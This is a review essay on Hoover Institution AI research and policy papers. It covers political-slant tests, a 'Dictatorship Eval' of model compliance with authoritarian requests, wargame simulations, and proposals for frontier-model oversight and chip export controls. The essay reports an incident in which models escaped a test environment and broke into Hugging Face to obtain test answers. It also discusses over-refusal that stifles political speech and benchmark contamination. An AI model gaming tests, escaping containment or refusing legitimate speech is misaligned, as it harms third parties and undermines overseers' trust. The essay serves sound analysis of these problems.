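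Small changes in the instructions can matter more than the choice of judge. *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias* describes a rerun of a Washington Post test in which GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments about 80 percent of the time. The share fell to 62 percent without the Post's 30-word limit on answers, and to 34 percent without any of the Post's standing instructions.

Slant can also come from which sources a model can access. When Hall's lab asked models for voting advice in Japan, all of them recommended the Japanese Communist Party to left-of-centre voters. In *A ‘Radical’ Lab Races to Study AI’s Impact on Democracy* (Gilson, 2026), Hall attributes this to Japan's major news outlets blocking AI models while the party's newspaper keeps its archive open. A survey of readers would show that such advice was slanted, but not why.

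The 2025 rankings are out of date because newer models have replaced the ones the team tested. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 describes the model as much more likely than its predecessor to acknowledge opposing views in political discussions. Finding out whether users notice would require new ratings, but Hall told Harrison that surveys this large cost too much to run regularly.

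### Testing whether models will help an autocrat

In 2026 Hall's Free Systems lab moved from studying what models say about politics to testing what they will do for someone seeking power. *The Dictatorship Eval* describes 138 scenarios based on the methods of past authoritarians, such as mass surveillance and planned disinformation. Some involve an AI company abusing its power, for instance by using customer data to find the company's critics. Hall wrote the requests at six levels of difficulty. At the lowest level he asked outright. Higher levels included euphemisms, conversations over several turns and requests built around documents. At the top level he asked for a routine change to software whose code made its repressive purpose obvious.

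Hall tested five models in March 2026. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 resisted every direct request, Gemini 3.1 Pro resisted most, Grok 4 complied with half, and DeepSeek V3.2 complied with nearly 80 percent. When Hall spread the request over several turns, Claude and GPT still resisted completely, while DeepSeek complied every time.

In the coding tasks the differences almost vanished, and all five models did nearly everything he asked. GPT-5.4, for example, fixed a bug in a social credit database without questioning what it was for. Hall concludes that models "cannot evaluate the systems they contribute to", but his own examples suggest this is too strong. Claude refused to improve software for targeting dissidents, and in another case it raised a "significant concern" about the code but made the change anyway. Making models better at recognising problems would not by itself prevent cases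 like the second.

AI models also scored the answers, in rotation so that none graded its own. Hall had objected when companies used AI models to measure political slant. That objection is weaker here because a refusal is easier to recognise than slant, but he had not yet compared the models' scores with human ones when he published the results.

A bigger difficulty is that the score rewards refusal, so a model that refused everything would get full marks. Refusing can also serve an autocrat. According to the Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech* (2026), products built on many major language models could be spreading restrictions on speech that reflect some governments' efforts to stifle criticism. In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested ten models. When one experiment changed only the country in each request, Chinese models refused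 much more often for China than for a foreign or fictional place. They were also more reluctant to help organise people than to help express an opinion, even for a peaceful gathering in support of the government. A model could therefore refuse to help a citizen organise a march while helping an official build a surveillance system.

*AuAu* (2026) tested 17 models from the United States, the European Union, Russia and China and found substantial authoritarian tendencies in all of them. A model's origin did not predict how strong these tendencies were, which complicates the contrast between companies. A simple authoritarian instruction from the operator, the business or agency running the service, greatly increased the tendencies, and only two models were robust to it. Hall ran his test without operator instructions, so his results may be too favourable to apply to a service that a government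 sets up itself.

After Anthropic trained Opus 4.8 with Hall's test, the model scored better on it than earlier ones, according to Free Systems. But Hall had put every scenario online, and a model trained on a test can score higher without becoming more resistant to requests outside the test. He now wants new scenarios that stay secret. *The Alignment Tax*, a Live in the Future blog post, reports that, of 20 models, Claude Fable 5 refused 91 percent of requests and Llama 4 Maverick none. Claude's high score is hard to interpret if Anthropic trained Fable 5 on the published scenarios too. Hall also thinks that the head of an AI company or a powerful official could always get around a model's safeguards, which no test of the public version would reveal.

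The lab publishes something new every week, and some of the work is much more preliminary. In one experiment, it gave some AI agents dull, repetitive tasks and little thanks, while others got praise and better feedback. The overworked agents became more critical of American capitalism and passed the attitude on through notes they wrote for later agents. Hall told Gilson that the lab still had to find out whether this affects the agents' work. So far, the result shows little more than that a model's stated opinions depend on its recent context.

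### AI models and human experts in a wargame

In *Human vs. Machine* (2024), Schneider, Max Lamparth and colleagues had human experts play through a simulated crisis between the United States and China in two moves, with 21 possible actions. They then had language models play in the experts' place and compared the choices.

People and models agreed on about half of the actions. On the rest they differed systematically, in ways that depended on which model was used. How aggressive a model was and how many actions it chose also depended on whether it wrote out a discussion among imaginary team members or simply stated what the team would do. In the written discussions, the imaginary players hardly engaged with one another. The models also failed to account for the players' backgrounds and personal preferences, which is a serious fault when simulating generals and diplomats who disagree.

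The models in this study date from early 2024 or before, so their choices do not show what current models would do. The finding about method has dated less. If changing how the researchers ask can make a model more warlike, a single set-up cannot show how AI would behave in a crisis. The study measured how closely the models resembled experts, but the experts knew that nobody would die, and a model that disagreed with them was not necessarily wrong. A defence ministry would want to know about this resemblance before using AI players to rehearse a crisis cheaply, but if it wanted AI advice during a real crisis, it would need evidence of whether the advice was good.

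Career records show what people did, and a cleaned-up version of the DeepSeek data would still be useful in ten years, but they can't explain why someone moved. Ratings are the right evidence on whether the public trusts a chatbot, since trust depends on perception, but a company that relied on them alone would be training its models only to seem fair. Simulations let a researcher change one detail and see the effect, as Schneider's team did with the imaginary discussions and Liu and colleagues did with the name of a country. Simulation results go out of date fastest because each applies to particular models under particular instructions. Hall's test is cheap enough to rerun on every new model, which makes it the most useful of these projects for following AI as it changes, provided he keeps some of the scenarios secret.

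## Policy arguments: how to govern frontier AI and compete with China

Hoover's main policy papers on AI contain almost no new data and base their arguments on history and experience in government. They disagree about basic matters, such as whether anyone can control how AI develops and whether a large American lead over China makes war more or less likely.

### What governments should test

The most detailed plan is *Defense Against the AI Dark Arts* (Zelikow, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2024), which urges the United States and its allies to prepare for what "the worst people in the world" might do with advanced AI. Philip Zelikow, who directed the staff of the 9/11 Commission, led the team. His co-authors were Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace; Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google; and Jason Matheny, president of the RAND Corporation.

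They describe two threats. One is that hostile governments or criminals will use the most advanced models for biological weapons, cyberattacks or something nobody has foreseen. The other is that people will lose control of a very capable model whose goals differ from those its makers intended. They take no position on how soon AI might match people at nearly all mental work, and treat that uncertainty as a reason to prepare.

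Their main argument is that governments have to study dangerous models that companies' product testing would miss. A company tests the model it plans to sell, but an enemy could train a quite different one on military or criminal data. Companies would earn little from studying such models, and they lack the secret intelligence that governments hold. Governments will sometimes have to create a dangerous capability to counter it, much as vaccine researchers work with dangerous viruses. But private companies have the computing power and most of the skilled people, so the plan depends on a very large public-private partnership.

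Zelikow and colleagues write that companies developing commercial models "should not grade their own homework". In their view, governments need not repeat every expensive test, but they must be able to judge the companies' tests and explain their conclusions to the public. They are stricter about open-weight models, and want a presumption against releasing the most advanced ones before an independent evaluation, because users can remove the safeguards and nobody can recall a model after its release. They admit that such limits would only slow the spread of dangerous abilities.

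The plan has three circles of international cooperation. The smallest would do the secret work on threats and defences. It would grow out of the partnership between the American and British AI safety institutes, and other intelligence allies would not join automatically. A larger circle would include the countries that supply chips, software and other essentials. One option, discussed but not endorsed, is for these countries to share the benefits of safe AI with states that accept safeguards, with export controls helping to enforce the deal. The widest circle would share scientific findings with everyone. Zelikow told the Hoover Institution that China could take part in a suppliers' group and in talks on general safety, but not in the smallest circle.

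The weak point is the government's dependence on the companies it is supposed to judge. Evaluators who will need a company's engineers and computers later have a reason to be lenient. Zelikow and his co-authors also say governments would have an interest in these companies' profits, because public money could not replace private investment. They want the evaluators to keep their distance from regulators, partly to protect trade secrets, but say much less about distance from the companies.

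Events since 2024 have mostly gone against the plan, which was written in the hope that the incoming Trump administration would build on the American safety institute. At the Paris summit in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance said he had not come to talk about AI safety, according to the National Institute for Public Policy (2026). The institute is now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and its budget is just $10 million, as the Hoover historian Niall Ferguson (2026) notes in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*. In June 2026 President Trump signed an order asking some companies to voluntarily submit powerful new models for government review 30 days before release.

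Rice, who was national security adviser on September 11, 2001, spoke in June 2026 about the lessons of the attacks and government's inability to test the strongest AI tools. Zegart took up the same problem on a Stanford podcast that October. Morgan (2026), in *How Frontier Technology Is Rewriting the Rules of Power*, summarises her concern that companies increasingly hold the expertise in new technology, which leaves blind spots in national defence and could expose the United States to a technological "Pearl Harbor". The podcast also covers why frontier models need independent testing and what a hack that summer revealed about corporate power.

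OpenAI had disclosed the hack in July. During a test, its models escaped from a closed environment, exploited an unknown software flaw and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to get the test's answers. Hugging Face's security team noticed suspicious activity. Fortune (2026) published the complaint that if the companies had kept quiet, no independent institution would have discovered the incident or made them disclose it.

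This is a good argument for outside scrutiny, but it also complicates the case for more testing, because the test caused the harm. An independent tester with a poorly isolated test environment could have caused the same break-in. Zelikow and his co-authors anticipated this kind of problem in 2024, when they wrote that governments would have to regulate the safety of evaluation work as they do research on the most dangerous germs.

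### An institute sponsored by industry

By December 2026 Zelikow had decided that the country couldn't wait for formal federal regulation. He wrote his new report, *Charting a Course through the Storm*, on behalf of a Hoover team after months of private workshops with leading companies, governments and outside experts. According to the Hoover Institution, the report calls on the private sector to sponsor an independent nonprofit institute that would quickly pool good engineering practice and share standards as they develop.

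The government would act at the same time, using powers and money it already has. It would make its pre-release reviews of models more transparent to reassure the public, and set up a joint warning centre to combine foreign and domestic information from all sources. Zelikow worked on the 9/11 Commission, which blamed the failure to prevent the attacks partly on agencies that did not share foreign and domestic intelligence with each other.

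Zelikow distinguishes "vertical" hazards, which come from future rogue models, from "horizontal" dangers, which companies and governments across the system already face, especially in cyberspace. He wants the institute to cover the whole system, not just a few developers. The Hugging Face break-in supports this broader scope because it began as a vertical failure inside OpenAI and became a horizontal one when it reached another company's servers. An institute limited to the big developers might have been unable to help the people who had to respond.

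Ferguson lists several precedents that suggest a body funded by industry can be independent. In the 1890s Underwriters Laboratories began certifying products for safety, and its standards became practically compulsory once insurers, retailers and building codes adopted them. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, every American nuclear utility joined the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) supervises stockbrokers and is funded by their firms, but a federal agency oversees it.

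Ferguson also quotes four conditions that Andrew Hall thinks such a system needs. Experts must make independent assessments, companies must be worse off if they stay out, participation must be broad enough to prevent free-riding, and regulators, insurers or courts must back the judgments. Zelikow's institute is designed for broad participation and would have access to expert engineers. It is less clear what would happen to a company that refused to join or ignored a standard.

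The 2024 paper suggests one answer. Courts deciding whether a company was careless often look at what its industry considers reasonable, so a company that ignored a respected standard could lose an expensive lawsuit. But the paper also calls for standards to provide "safe harbors", which protect companies that comply. This gives the sponsors a strong reason to keep the standards easy to meet. The paper's other safeguard is a government that can check private evaluations itself, which is hard to do with a budget of $10 million a year.

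The institute's independence depends less on its sponsors' money than on who appoints its leaders, whether a sponsor can stop paying after an unfavorable verdict, and whether the institute can publish findings its sponsors dislike. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* similarly argued in July 2026 that design choices would decide whether a proposed version of FINRA for AI worked.

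There are also alternatives to Zelikow's idea. Rubio-Licht (2026), in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*, reports that leaders from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing a standards body to test advanced models before release. Demis Hassabis had proposed one in July. Anthropic and OpenAI were also expanding their work with outside evaluators, though Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, found many doubts about the evaluators' independence and the science of evaluation.

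Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, is more sceptical. In *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough*, Wheeler (2026) objects that the president's accord with AI companies lets them decide how much oversight they get. The same objection would apply to Zelikow's institute if its sponsors wrote its rules. His demand for a more transparent government review would help only if officials published enough for outsiders to judge the institute's work too.

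### Koonin's doubts about controlling development

Steven Koonin, a physicist and former under secretary for science at the US Department of Energy, thinks much of this debate confuses regulating the use of AI with controlling its development. In *Regulating AI Development*, Koonin (2026) accepts that governments can regulate how people use AI in hiring, lending, medicine or policing, and notes that many already do. He doubts that they can control the development of more capable models around the world, and gives three reasons.

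Koonin sees no way to verify AI development comparable to the methods for detecting nuclear and biological weapons programs. A nuclear weapons program needs reactors or enrichment plants, which inspectors can visit and satellites can see. A biological weapons program is easier to hide, but suppliers can screen orders for dangerous DNA, and a government may reveal its program by vaccinating its own people against a rare disease. AI models can be copied in seconds, and a rented computer cluster training one looks the same from the outside as a cluster forecasting the weather.

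Another reason is self-interest. Countries tend to keep agreements when they give up little by doing so and break them when they would give up a lot, and AI promises military as well as economic power. Koonin expects democracies to obey a treaty in public view while authoritarian states treat it as optional, so the treaty would bind the wrong countries. His last reason is that AI is useful to almost everyone. A limit on nuclear weapons barely affects a cancer doctor or a farmer, but a limit on AI could deprive both of useful tools, and Koonin doubts that any government could maintain it for long.

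The verification argument is weaker for frontier AI than Koonin suggests. His example is a model with 70 billion parameters, but training the most advanced models takes huge data centres full of scarce chips. Zelikow and his co-authors say that only a handful of companies can do the highest-level work and that a few countries dominate the supply of hardware outside China. Ferguson lists chip factories, lithography machines and electricity among the limits on the AI race. Inspectors could count this hardware even if they could not tell what each computer was doing.

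Koonin's argument is stronger about what happens later. Once one company has shown that something is possible, others can often copy it more cheaply, and control over the first data centre doesn't help with an open-weight model already on thousands of hard drives. Physical controls may therefore give governments more time at the frontier without stopping an ability from spreading. The value of that time depends on how well governments use it, which is why Zelikow emphasises defences so heavily.

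Koonin also argues that an AI company could escape strict supervision by moving abroad or releasing its model openly, whereas a bank needs a charter and access to the central bank. But American AI companies need chips, electricity and a lot of capital, and they cannot easily move all of these abroad. Zelikow and colleagues add that the Defense Production Act already lets a president claim priority over chips and demand information from companies. American officials therefore have more leverage than Koonin allows, though using it harshly could drive away talent and investment.

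The two plans overlap in practice. Zelikow told the Hoover Institution that a ban on research would probably be futile, and both men want better defences and continued American leadership. They differ most on what should happen before a model is released. Koonin doubts that requiring formal safety tests before release would work, because models change quickly and have many uses. He would instead require frontier companies to record their models' capabilities, test results and incidents, and to share these records confidentially with a government body.

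That is a legal duty, so Koonin, though sceptical about regulation, wants more compulsion here than Trump's voluntary review provides. His version would also let officials monitor a company continuously rather than examine one model shortly before launch. Its disadvantage is that the files would be confidential. Zelikow wants a review that reassures the public, and confidential files can't do that unless people already trust the officials who read them.

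Koonin favours narrow international agreements where the harm is severe and the legitimate uses are few. His candidates include AI that designs biological or chemical weapons, attacks on the systems that control nuclear weapons, and autonomous weapons without meaningful human control. He also wants public money for research into how models work internally, because better understanding could eventually make verification easier.

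### Ferguson's two races

Ferguson agrees with Koonin that the danger is serious but reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. He describes two "barely controlled" races, one between a few American companies and the other between the United States and China. He compares the companies to the mafia families in *The Godfather*, fighting over a new market with nobody strong enough to restrain them. He wants the companies to make a binding agreement to stop releasing ever more advanced models to the public. Koonin's point about AI's benefits applies strongly to this proposal, because many satisfied customers would lose access.

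The race with China worries Ferguson more. The United States is ahead in AI and has declared that it wants global dominance. In spring 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that found serious flaws in widely used software, some of them decades old. Ferguson reasons that Xi Jinping could sensibly fear an American cyberattack before China catches up, and that China might then act first. The obvious target would be Taiwan, whose factories make nearly all the most advanced chips. China could start by claiming the right to collect customs duties on Taiwan's imports and daring the United States to resist, and it might not need to invade.

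Ferguson proposes détente, with an arms control agreement that covers AI. He wants the two countries to use their joint dominance to stop models as powerful as Mythos from spreading, as the nuclear powers tried to do with the bomb in the 1960s.

His history doesn't fully support this. He concedes that the Soviet Union would not discuss arms limits until it had caught up, but argues that China needs to talk now because it is behind and therefore vulnerable. The Soviet Union was behind and vulnerable in the late 1940s too, and it built a bomb instead of negotiating or attacking. His direct evidence of Chinese fear is also slight. He cites an article in which China's minister of state security calls for protecting strategic assets and doing more research on the risks of frontier technology, measures any cautious government might want.

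He also says almost nothing about verification, the hard part of an agreement. Zelikow and colleagues point out that the first Soviet-American nuclear agreement took eighteen years, and that governments controlled the weapons, whereas companies control AI. Ferguson's agreement would have to come much sooner. He cites Anthropic's estimate that open-source models and foreign programs would match Mythos within six to eighteen months. Any deal to contain such models would have to come before then, because two governments cannot withdraw a model that anyone can download.

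Even so, Ferguson identifies a risk that Koonin hardly considers. Koonin recommends American leadership as a goal in itself because he argues that some country will lead and it should be a democracy. But if a large American lead frightens China into a crisis over Taiwan, the policy could cause the disaster it is meant to prevent. Neither man offers a way to estimate how likely that is.

### The dispute over chips

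Matt Pottinger, a visiting fellow who was deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, has argued for strict controls on chip sales. He made the case in the *Wall Street Journal* in January 2025 with Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. Their premise was that AI will soon matter enormously to military and economic power. They argued that America's advantage depends on advanced chips that China struggles to make, so Washington should tighten its controls and stop smugglers from getting around them. Amodei had a commercial interest, since Anthropic competes with Chinese companies.

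Other fellows doubt that export controls can do so much. Koonin says countries have evaded past controls by buying through third countries and developing their own technology. DeepSeek's success with limited chips and a mostly home-grown staff also suggests that controls have limits, as does the Review's warning about a separate Chinese industry. In 2024 Zelikow and his co-authors said that American open-weight models could help China avoid many of the controls' effects.

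These are reasons to think controls are not enough, but they don't show that controls fail. Smuggled chips cost more and arrive later, and engineers who have learned to do more with fewer chips could do even more with a larger supply. To settle the question, someone would have to estimate how much computing power Chinese companies have now and how much they would have without the controls. None of these fellows' papers contains such an estimate.

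Ferguson agrees with Pottinger that access to chips is a large part of America's lead, but he worries that Taiwan's factories will become more tempting if the controls leave China far behind. He relies on a figure from Anthropic, which wrote in May 2026 that America would have about eleven times as much computing power as China's AI sector if Washington strengthened its restrictions. Later in the paper, he treats this as an advantage the United States already has. The risk he describes doesn't depend on the exact ratio, but this makes the present gap look more certain than it does in his source.

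The United States has both loosened and tightened its controls on chip exports. In May 2025 the Commerce Department rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule, a Biden-era rule on chip exports worldwide, two days before it was due to take effect. The department said the rule would have "stifled American innovation", according to the National Institute for Public Policy. Since November 19, 2026, a newer rule has required a licence for advanced chips intended for data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*. Chinese developers had been renting time abroad on chips they could not import. In early December Congress was considering further controls as part of the annual defence bill, according to The Washington Sun.

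The November rule partly avoids Koonin's verification problem because it depends on who the customer is, which the data centre's owner can find out. Officials don't have to work out from the outside whether a data centre is training a chatbot or forecasting the weather. A Chinese company could still hide behind a foreign subsidiary or a middleman, so the rule's effectiveness will depend on how well owners check their customers and how well officials check the owners.
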